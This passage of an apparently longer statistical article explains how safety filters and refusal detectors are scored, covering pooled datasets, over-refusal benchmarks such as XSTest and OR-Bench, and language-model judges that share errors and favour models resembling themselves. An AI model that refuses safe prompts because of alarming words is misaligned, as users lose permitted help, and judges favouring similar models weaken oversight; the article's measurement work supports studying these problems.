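Weather forecasters have the same problem when they pool places with different climates. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a hypothetical planet with two islands where the weather is so unpredictable that a forecaster can do no better than draw each forecast at random from the island's own climate. Temperatures average α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Three common skill scores for the pooled forecasts all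 rose as α increased. When α is 1.28, the event occurs on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and the pooled forecasts have a J of 0.64, the same as the filter.

They found a large effect in real forecasts too. When they pooled 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, the equitable threat score (Gilbert's 1884 "ratio of success") was about 0.415. When they sorted the places into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, it was about 0.28. Some of that gap comes from weighting, because forecasts did better where rain was common and those places supplied most of the hits. In another of their island examples, one island scored about 0 and the other 0.53, but the pooled score was 0.50.

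Whether the filter's 0.64 is misleading depends on what someone uses it to claim. If an operator's posts come from those two sources in those proportions, the filter catches 82% of the harmful ones. But the operator could do as well by flagging posts according to their source, and the filter would be useless on a service with only one source.

Safety tests often take harmful and benign items from different datasets. Gupta and Tanwisuth took 400 unsafe requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 200 from *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that sound dangerous whether or not they are. All 250 of their safe requests came from *XSTest*. Suppose a chatbot refused 90% of HarmBench requests and 20% of *XSTest* requests, regardless of harm. It would have a J of 0.47 and a d′ of about 1.3, even though it couldn't tell harmful requests from safe ones within *XSTest*. Differences between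 the two datasets could therefore explain some of the study's high d′ values. The comparison between system prompts is more reliable because the requests stayed the same.

The remedy is to calculate J within each source and average the results, weighted by the number of items. For the two-source filter, this average is zero, with a standard error of 0.07. It is noisier than the pooled score because each source has only ten items of one kind. HarmBench has no safe requests, so a developer would have to find or write some in the same style before using this remedy. A test designer can avoid the problem by taking harmful and benign items from each source in equal proportions, as Hu did for Safety-Flag.

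Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before trusting any other result. A filter's developer could run a similar check by shuffling the flags at random among items from the same source and recalculating J. In the two-source example, the shuffled J would still average 0.64, so a filter would have to score above that to show that it uses the content.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

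The earlier reference keyword list caught 60% of harmful posts and flagged 5% of benign ones, for a J of 0.55. That score depends on alarming words being much more common in harmful posts. A contrast set removes this difference by pairing harmful items with harmless ones that use similar words, such as a question about how to shoot a portrait. Every prompt in *XSTest* contains a safety-related word or phrase, so a list that included all of those terms would flag every prompt and have a J of zero.

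A shorter list could do worse than that. Suppose it flags 70% of the harmless prompts in a contrast set but only 50% of the harmful ones, because the harmful ones happen to use milder words. Its J is then −0.20. If a share x of a test's items comes from the contrast set and the rest are ordinary posts, with the same balance of harmful and benign items in both parts, the list's J is

J = 0.55 − 0.75x,

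which is zero when x is about 73%. The test designer's choice of x therefore decides whether a filter that only looks for words seems useful, worthless or harmful.

*XSTest* attributes needless refusals largely to lexical overfitting, where models react to words instead of what the user is asking. It cites Llama 2 models that refused more safe prompts than the Mistral models in the same test, despite being ten times the size and generally more capable. It also suggests that training on contrasting examples might help.

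Reacting to alarming words doesn't explain most of Hu's results. Five of the six general-purpose models had a J between 0.64 and 0.79 on the *XSTest* items, and all five did worse on BeaverTails, where J ranged from −0.01 to 0.52. A filter that relied mainly on alarming words should have done better on BeaverTails. The comparison is limited because Hu asked the models to flag prompts instead of answering them, and because some of the models may have trained on the *XSTest* prompts, which have been public since 2023.

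The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 97% of the safe prompts and had a J of 0.03, but the words in the prompts may not have been the cause. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate fell to 33% and its J rose to 0.64. Rewording the instruction while keeping the original letters gave a J of 0.50.

To check whether a filter relies on particular words, a developer can run it and a keyword list on both ordinary posts and a contrast set, then publish both J values for each. If the filter beats the list only on ordinary posts, it may just have learned a better set of keywords. With matched pairs, the developer can also count how often the filter flags the harmful item and passes its harmless twin. A filter that responds only to what the twins share gets no pairs right, while one that flags items by coin flip gets about a quarter right.

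### Items that earlier models got wrong

Some test designers choose items because existing models fail on them. *OR-Bench* (2024) measures needless refusals with about 80,000 prompts. Its developers generated toxic prompts in ten categories, rewrote them and kept the versions that an automated moderator judged safe. Among older models, an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of these prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models often refused far fewer, so *OR-Bench* also includes a harder set of about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

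This method exaggerates the false-alarm rates of the models used to select the prompts. Suppose five models each refuse a random 10% of 80,000 safe prompts, with no prompt harder than any other. About 685 prompts will get at least three refusals, and the five models will refuse those prompts 61% of the time on average. A sixth model of the same quality, not used in the selection, would refuse 10% of them. If all six models refuse 85% of harmful requests, the five have an average J of 0.24 and the sixth has a J of 0.75.

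Real prompts differ in difficulty, so a new model would probably refuse more of the hard set than of the full one. But the models that helped select the prompts are at a disadvantage. A random flagger has an expected J of zero regardless of how the prompts were selected. A good filter can therefore get a J near or below zero on a test made from other filters' failures. This is not evidence that a random flagger would do as well on ordinary posts.

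A hard set is still useful for finding weaknesses and for comparing models that weren't used to select it. The false-alarm rate used to calculate J should come from a random sample of the full set.

### Picking the best of many tries

The three values of J for Llama-3.1-8B came from small changes to one prompt. Developers commonly try many prompts, thresholds or versions of a filter and report the best score, which is partly luck.

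On a test with 100 harmful and 100 benign items, the best of 20 independent coin-flippers will have a J of about 0.13 on average. The table gives the expected best J for tests of different sizes, using the normal approximation:

| Coin-flippers tried | 100 harmful, 100 benign | 700 harmful, 700 benign | 27 harmful, 973 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
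| 200 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The last column is the worst although it has 1,000 items, because the hit rate depends on only 27 of them.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed using the expected best score of several random classifiers as the baseline. They call it the maximum random baseline. If G(k) is the probability that one random classifier gets at most k of n items right, the probability that t independent ones all get at most k right is G(k)ᵗ. The baseline is therefore

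expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k × [G(k)ᵗ − G(k − 1)ᵗ],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n. With 100 items and two possible answers, ten tries raise the baseline from 0.50 to 0.575. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 tries to raise it that far.

They tested six language models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 multiple-choice tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. For each combination of model, task and number of examples, they tried up to 200 different choices of examples and kept the best score. This score beat ordinary chance in 255 of the 288 combinations, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the maximum random baseline. In two sets of published results based on ten prompts each, only 3% and 6% of the above-chance scores failed to beat that baseline.

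The stronger baseline should also help predict whether the chosen prompt will beat chance on new items, though the evidence depends on the score, much as it does for filters. The prompt beat chance on new items 73% of the time. Beating ordinary chance at first predicted this with an accuracy of 0.82, against 0.79 for beating the maximum baseline. But the other figures that Yauney and Mimno report imply a J of only 0.34 for ordinary chance and 0.60 for the maximum baseline. Nearly all the prompts that went on to succeed had first beaten ordinary chance, but so had about two-thirds of those that failed. Roughly 78% of the successful prompts and 18% of the failed ones had beaten the maximum baseline. The maximum baseline is the better check if a false claim of skill is worse than overlooking a good prompt.

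The formula assumes the tries are independent, but tries on the same filter rarely are. Suppose a filter gives each item a random score and its developer tries every possible threshold on 100 harmful and 100 benign items. The best J will average about 0.08, because neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same items. Treating those thresholds as 200 independent coin-flippers would set the baseline at 0.19, which is too strict. Yauney and Mimno leave dependence to later work.

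A score that beats the maximum baseline can still be partly luck. If 20 filters all have a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, their true J is 0.70, but the best of them will score about 0.79 on the test with 100 items of each kind. The developer should choose a filter on one set of items and publish its score on another. Even this fails if hundreds of teams use the same public test, since nobody knows the total number of tries. Developers often don't report their own number of tries either. In a sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 that studied prompts with worked examples, three reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those stated how many times it used the items.

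### Training on the test items

Peirce's imaginary mixture of an infallible forecaster and a random one describes a filter that has memorized part of a test. If the filter remembers the labels of a share m of the items and flags the rest at random, its J is m. If it has a true J of J₀ on items it has never seen, its measured score is

J = m + (1 − m) × J₀.

A filter that has memorized a fifth of the test (m = 0.20) and has a J of 0.50 on the rest (J₀) will score 0.60 overall. Solving for J₀ gives (J − m)/(1 − m), which is a skill score whose reference is a filter that only memorizes. m is hard to estimate because developers may not publish their training data, and a filter can benefit from close copies of an item as well as exact ones.

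Two of the four dedicated filters in Hu's comparison, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. WildGuard had the highest average J of the four. Even if memorization had given it a perfect J on its own benchmark, it would still have averaged 0.71 on the other five. That is higher than the overall averages of the other three filters, so this overlap can't explain its lead. Hu reports results with and without the overlapping benchmarks, which is good practice, but writing new test items after the filter's release is safer.

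### Error rates that change with the content

Even when J is measured on fresh items, it may apply only to content similar to the test items. OLMo-2-7B had a J of 0.75 on Hu's items from *XSTest* but −0.01 on those from BeaverTails.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, tested 19 filters on eight domains. They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as companies' codes of conduct and data protection law, and had language models write examples that broke particular rules. The models then wrote a safe counterpart on the same topic for each. The table shows results for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Kang and colleagues report the hit rates and F1, while F and J are what those figures imply if each domain has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items:

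| Domain | H | F1 | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law (GDPR) | 3% | 0.06 | 10% | −0.07 |
| Education | 23% | 0.34 | 15% | 0.08 |
| Human resources (service companies) | 24% | 0.36 | 7% | 0.17 |
| Code generation | 29% | 0.39 | 20% | 0.09 |
| Social media (messaging) | 55% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.33 |
| Finance | 61% | 0.59 | 47% | 0.14 |
| Legal practice | 66% | 0.57 | 67% | −0.01 |
| Cybersecurity | 76% | 0.84 | 6% | 0.70 |

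Legal practice would rank second by hit rate alone, but the filter flagged safe and unsafe legal items equally often. The two kinds can be distinguished, since IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had an implied J of about 0.63 on the same items.

Another filter in the comparison, Llama Guard 3 1B, caught between 44% and 53% of unsafe items in every domain. Its F1 was always within a point of what a random flagger with the same hit rate would get on a balanced test. Such uniform results could mean the filter has no skill on this material, or that something went wrong when the researchers ran it.

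The high miss rates of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on Safety-Flag also depend on what share of the test's harmful items fall outside the filters' written policies. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the harm its policy covers and 90% of the rest. Its miss rate is 50% if half of the harmful items are outside the policy, but 18% if a tenth are. An operator whose rules match the filter's could therefore see a much lower miss rate than the one on the benchmark. In Kang and colleagues' test, ShieldGemma 9B caught 52% of unsafe cybersecurity items but only 1% of unsafe finance items.

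The false-alarm rate can vary just as much on a single platform. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled four sets of 1,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network:

- random posts from the whole platform
- moderated posts, which Bluesky's own system had labelled as harmful
- near-moderated posts, which resembled the moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky
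- safe posts from verified organizations.

They gave Gemini 3.5, a general-purpose model, Bluesky's policy and ran Llama Guard 4 with its own. Their published figures imply these rates:

| Posts | Harmful | Gemini: H | F | J | Llama Guard: H | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 67% | 1.5% | 0.65 | 42% | 11% | 0.31 |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 97% | 68% | 0.29 | 53% | 20% | 0.33 |
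| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 87% | 12% | 0.75 | 47% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Safe | 0% | – | 0% | – | – | 15% | – |

Gemini's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 68%. It was highest on the moderated posts because the benign posts in that set were ones Bluesky's system had wrongly labelled, so they too were chosen for an earlier filter's mistakes. Llama Guard's J was low in all the sets and varied little between them.

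Bluesky's own system has a J of zero on both the moderated and near-moderated posts. These zeros don't measure its skill, because the sets were chosen so that it had flagged every post in the first and none in the second. On random posts, it caught 12% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. This is clearly worse than Gemini, even though the hit rates are based on only about 27 posts and Gemini's has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

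On the moderated posts, Bluesky's system has an F1 of 0.91, the same as flagging everything. F1 also affects the comparison between Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Majumdar and colleagues use as its base. They conclude that Llama Guard is worse on all four sets. It is clearly worse on the random posts, where its J is 0.31 against Scout's 0.78. On the moderated posts, Llama Guard has a lower F1 (0.67 against 0.92) but a slightly higher J (0.33 against 0.23), because Scout flagged nearly three-quarters of the benign posts. With only about 163 benign posts in that set, the difference in J may be noise.

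Pooling the four sets would also inflate a real result. Majumdar and colleagues kept them separate, but over all 4,000 posts Gemini's J would be 0.86, higher than in any one set. A flagger that chose posts at random within each set, at Gemini's rate for that set, would get a pooled J of 0.59.

To estimate a filter's performance on a particular service, an operator can measure H and F separately for each kind of content. The overall hit rate is the average of the separate hit rates, weighted by each kind's share of the service's harmful posts. The overall false-alarm rate is weighted by shares of benign posts instead. The operator needs a labelled sample of the service's own posts to estimate those shares, and should repeat the measurement when the content or the policy changes. When Llama Guard 4 used Bluesky's policy instead of its own, its false-alarm rate on the safe posts fell from 15%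 to 4%, and its hit rate on random posts rose from 42% to 50%. Error rates measured on fixed items do not bound a filter's error rates when users change their requests.

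## What happens when models supply the labels

J, kappa and the other scores compare a filter's flags with labels, and on many tests those labels come from another program. In *RefusalBench*, three language models from Nvidia, Cohere and AI21 read nearly all the responses, and each of those responses got the label that most of the models chose. Other researchers label responses by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". These labelers also make mistakes, which can make a filter look better than it is if it makes the same ones, and worse if it doesn't.

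### Label errors unrelated to the filter's errors

Suppose the labeler's mistakes have nothing to do with the filter's. Among truly harmful items, the filter is as likely to flag those the labeler got wrong as those it got right, and the same holds among benign items. Let PPV be the share of the labeler's "harmful" labels that are right, and NPV the share of its "benign" labels that are right. The items labelled harmful are then a mixture, with a share PPV of truly harmful ones and the rest benign, so

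measured H = PPV × H + (1 − PPV) × F.

Similarly, for the items labelled benign,

measured F = (1 − NPV) × H + NPV × F.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured J = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true J.

*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) and *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) derive an equivalent result for the balanced error rate, which is (1 − J)/2. The second paper warns against confusing 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV with the rates at which labels get flipped. The distinction matters because PPV and NPV change with how common harm is, even when the labeler's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

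The table shows a filter with an H of 90% and an F of 10%, and so a true J of 0.80. The labeler recognizes 90% of harmful items and 95% of benign ones:

| Prevalence | PPV | NPV | Measured H | Measured F | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 86% | 18% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 48.6% | 99.4% | 49% | 10% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 99.9% | 22% | 10% | 0.12 |

J would be 0.80 in every row if the labels were perfect. Measured against these labels, it falls as harm becomes rarer, because a growing share of the items labelled harmful are actually benign. Even a perfect filter would get a J of only 0.48 at a prevalence of 5%.

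On any one test, the factor PPV + NPV − 1 is the same for every filter whose errors are unrelated to the labeler's, so it doesn't change their ranking. Comparisons between tests are less reliable because the factor can differ. A developer who moved this filter from a balanced test to a sample of live posts might see J drop from 0.68 to 0.38 and wrongly conclude that the filter performs poorly on real traffic.

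### Errors that the filter and the labeler share

The same filter and labeler can also produce a score that is too high. In a set of 10,000 posts, 500 are harmful. The labeler marks 450 of the harmful posts and 475 of the benign ones as harmful. The filter flags 450 harmful posts and 950 benign ones. If their errors are unrelated, the measured J is 0.38, as in the table. If the filter instead misses the same 50 harmful posts as the labeler, and its 950 false alarms include all 475 benign posts that the labeler got wrong, it flags all 925 posts labeled harmful and only 475 of the 9,075 labeled benign. The measured J is then 0.95.

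A perfect filter would score 0.48 on these labels, so the test would rank it far below a filter that copies the labeler's mistakes.

The covariance of flags and labels shows where the extra score comes from:

measured covariance = π(1 − π) × J of filter × J of labeler + π × c₁ + (1 − π) × c₀.

Here c₁ is the covariance of flags and labels among harmful posts, and c₀ is the same covariance among benign posts. Both are zero when the errors are unrelated. In the example, benign posts that both programs get wrong account for more than half of the measured covariance. When harm is rare, shared false positives can therefore inflate J more than shared false negatives.

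A filter trained on one model's labels can learn to copy that model's mistakes, and a test that uses the same model's labels will count those mistakes as correct. Unrelated models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for whether they shared a developer.

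Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which got credit for repeating the key's mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which lost credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

### Goel and colleagues' measure of shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa:

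CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Each model gives a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random with those probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement depends on a₁ and a₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option:

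expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where k is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers coincide if each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For plain yes-or-no decisions it is 1, and a₁ and a₂ are simply the models' accuracies.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what would be expected from two raters who each keep their usual rate of saying "harmful" but ignore the content, whereas CAPA measures agreement beyond what would be expected from two models that each keep their usual accuracy but make unrelated errors. Suppose two filters are each right on 90% of a balanced test, flag half the items, and make unrelated errors. They agree on 82% of the items. Kappa is 0.64, because two filters that flagged half the items at random would agree on 50%. CAPA is 0, because 82% is the agreement expected from two filters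 with that accuracy and unrelated errors.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Accuracy explains part of this, since models similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate, but the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

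Stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones gained more when the two made less similar mistakes. Among 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. These results are correlations from general knowledge and reasoning tasks. They are a reason to check for shared errors in safety labels, but they don't show how common those errors are.

CAPA can also be positive because some items are harder than others. Suppose two filters each miss 40% of harmful items and flag 2% of benign ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. On a balanced test their CAPA is 0.22, because both make most of their mistakes on the harmful half. Anyone checking for shared blind spots should look at harmful and benign items separately.

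More recent evidence suggests that choosing labelers from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single judge.

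If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as variable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judgments per item from five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways, ρ was 0.21 and the formula gives about 3.5. For the three frontier models it gives 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Errors of frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two kinds added more independent information than adding another frontier model would.

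*RefusalBench* barred models from judging responses from their own maker's chatbots, so models from AI21 and Meta judged the responses from Nvidia's chatbot. This guards against judges favouring their own maker's models, but it doesn't prevent several judges from making the same mistake about a response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge, though it tested only two judges of that kind.

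### Two filters in a row

Operators often run one filter on the request and another on the response, or two filters on the same text, and block if either flags. If each filter misses 10% of harmful posts and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful posts get past both.

Two filters' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some posts are hard for every filter to catch. Suppose 90% of harmful posts are blatant and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and each filter misses 82% of them. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful posts overall. If the filters' misses are unrelated within each kind of post, 6.8% of harmful posts get past both, nearly seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.64, not far from what Hossain and colleagues measured for frontier judges on a different task.

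The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter independently flags 5% of benign posts, the pair flags 9.75%. The pair's J is then 0.93 − 0.10, or about 0.83, slightly lower than the 0.85 for either filter alone. When 1% of posts are harmful, adding the second filter stops about three more harmful posts in 10,000 and blocks about 470 more benign ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 145 times as bad as a false alarm. If the filters' misses were independent, that threshold would be about 52.

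Overlap between the filters' false alarms instead makes the pair look better, because a harmless post that both filters flag is blocked only once. An operator can avoid guessing about either overlap by running both filters on the same hand-labelled posts and scoring the pair as one filter.

### An audit of a phrase-matching refusal detector

Refusal detectors that search for phrases are quick to write but easy to trust too much. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) audited one while studying bias. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, and collected two sets of 360 responses. The "declarative" prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and the "operational" prompts asked what action to take. The detector labelled a response a refusal if it contained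 "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters.

In the declarative set, the detector flagged 67 responses. One person checked them all and confirmed 63 as refusals, for a precision of 94%. Every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1 8B. The detector flagged one response each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and both were false alarms. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the detector would recognize refusals from Gemma or Mistral, whose wording might differ.

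The operational set shows more clearly why precision is not enough. The first version of the detector found 71 refusals there, and the audit gives no reason to think any of them was a false alarm. But it had missed 20 others, because Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the search looked for a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans:

| Operational set, Llama only | American prompts | North Korean prompts | Ratio |
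|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 60 | 60 | |
| Refusals found at first | 33 | 38 | 1.15 |
| Refusals found after the fix | 33 | 58 | 1.76 |

If the corrected search found every refusal, the original search had a hit rate of 100% on the American prompts and 66% on the North Korean ones. Its flags were reliable, but its misses hid most of the difference the study was meant to measure.

Precision is calculated only from the responses the detector flagged, so it doesn't measure how many refusals the detector missed. Kashif and colleagues searched the responses it passed for other refusal phrases and found no more refusals, but they didn't read a random sample. In the declarative set, if they had read a random 100 of the 293 passed responses and found no refusals, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most seven remained, and that the detector's hit rate was therefore at least 90%.

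### Correcting a measured refusal rate

An evaluator who knows a detector's error rates can correct the refusal rate it reports. Here H and F are the detector's own rates, the shares of true refusals and of other responses that it labels as refusals, and J is the difference between them. As Collot and colleagues point out, a chatbot with a true refusal rate of x has a measured rate of y = F + Jx. Solving for x gives

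x = (y − F) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. If a detector with an H of 90% and an F of 5% labels 20% of responses as refusals, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%.

H and F come from a hand-labelled sample, so they have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

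[ y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + x² H(1 − H)/m₁ ] / J²,

where n is the number of responses the detector labelled, m₁ is the number of true refusals in the hand-labelled sample, and m₀ is the number of other responses in it. Dividing by J² makes the result very uncertain when J is small. The table assumes a true refusal rate of 20%, 1,000 responses, and 100 hand-labelled responses of each kind:

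| H | F | J | Measured rate | Standard error of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 23% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 32% | 6 points |
| 65% | 35% | 0.3 | 41% | 14 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 47% | 44 points |

Both rates in the last row are useless. The measured rate has a standard error of only 1.6 points, but it is 27 points too high.

Evaluators can sometimes get a more precise estimate by skipping the detector and using the hand labels directly. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of hand labels to correct a detector's output with using them to label a random sample of responses. If the detector's two error rates are equal, their formula implies that correction is less precise whenever J is below about 0.71. If only 10% of responses are refusals, J has to be at least 0.86 for correction to be as precise. They tested seven language models as judges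 of which chatbot response people would prefer, and for all seven, hand labels alone would have been more precise.

### Detector errors that differ between models

The correction assumes that H and F are the same for the hand-labelled responses and the ones the evaluator wants to measure. The two sets can have quite different refusal rates, but if H or F differs between them, the correction can make a comparison worse.

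Suppose two chatbots each refuse 20% of requests, and the detector's F is 2% for both. Its H is 95% for the first chatbot but 65% for the second, which words its refusals differently. The measured rates are 20.6% and 14.6%. An evaluator who has hand-labelled only the first chatbot's responses will use its H and F for both chatbots, and so correct the rates to 20.0% and 13.5%. The correction widens the false gap from 6 points to 6.5, because dividing by a J below 1 enlarges every difference, real or not. It also enlarged Claude Haiku's false trend in toxicity when Yue and Vance applied it in the study of news comments.

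The correction would not have fixed the North Korean comparison either. The first detector found 71 of 91 refusals overall, or 78%, with no known false alarms. Dividing both groups' rates by 0.78 leaves their ratio at 1.15.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure with a judge that marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The estimates of its lead over Qwen were:

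| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate hand labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models gave the wrong sign for the difference between them, and an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate error rates corrected the overconfidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of the hand labels and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on the test responses and its average on the hand-labelled ones. It relies less on a poor judge, and it was the only method to get the sign right, although it overstated Gemma's lead.

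Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J, with a confidence interval. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

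### Choosing responses to label by hand

To validate a detector, the hand-labelled sample has to include responses that it passed as well as ones it flagged, and reviewers should pick both at random. Suppose a detector flags 150 of 1,000 responses. Reviewers check 50 of those and find two that aren't refusals, then check 170 of the other 850 and find six refusals. Each flagged response they check stands for three, and each passed one for five, so the estimated number of refusals is

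150 − 2 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 174,

or 17.4%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. This is a simple form of the stratified sampling that Wei and colleagues proposed for platforms. The estimate has no J in the denominator, and it doesn't assume that the detector's errors are the same everywhere. Yue and Vance used a more elaborate version on the news comments, and 1,000 hand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

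The sample also needs:

- responses from every model in the comparison, with enough refusals and non-refusals from each to estimate H and F separately
- responses from every group or condition that the evaluator plans to compare, such as the two nationalities in Kashif and colleagues' study
- more non-refusals than refusals if refusals are rare, since the uncertainty in F then matters most; by Lee and colleagues' rule, a measured rate of 23% and equal error rates call for about three non-refusals per refusal
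- labels from people who haven't seen the detector's verdict, with at least two people labelling some of the same responses so that the evaluator can measure their agreement
- a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

When a filter is scored against a model's labels, having people review only the items on which the two disagree saves effort but misses the errors they share. In the example with 10,000 posts, the filter and the labeler disagree on 475 posts, and the labeler is right about all of them. Reviewers who checked only those posts would change no labels, and the measured J would stay at 0.95. They would find the 475 benign posts that both programs label harmful, and the 50 harmful posts that both label benign, only if they also checked posts on which the two agree.
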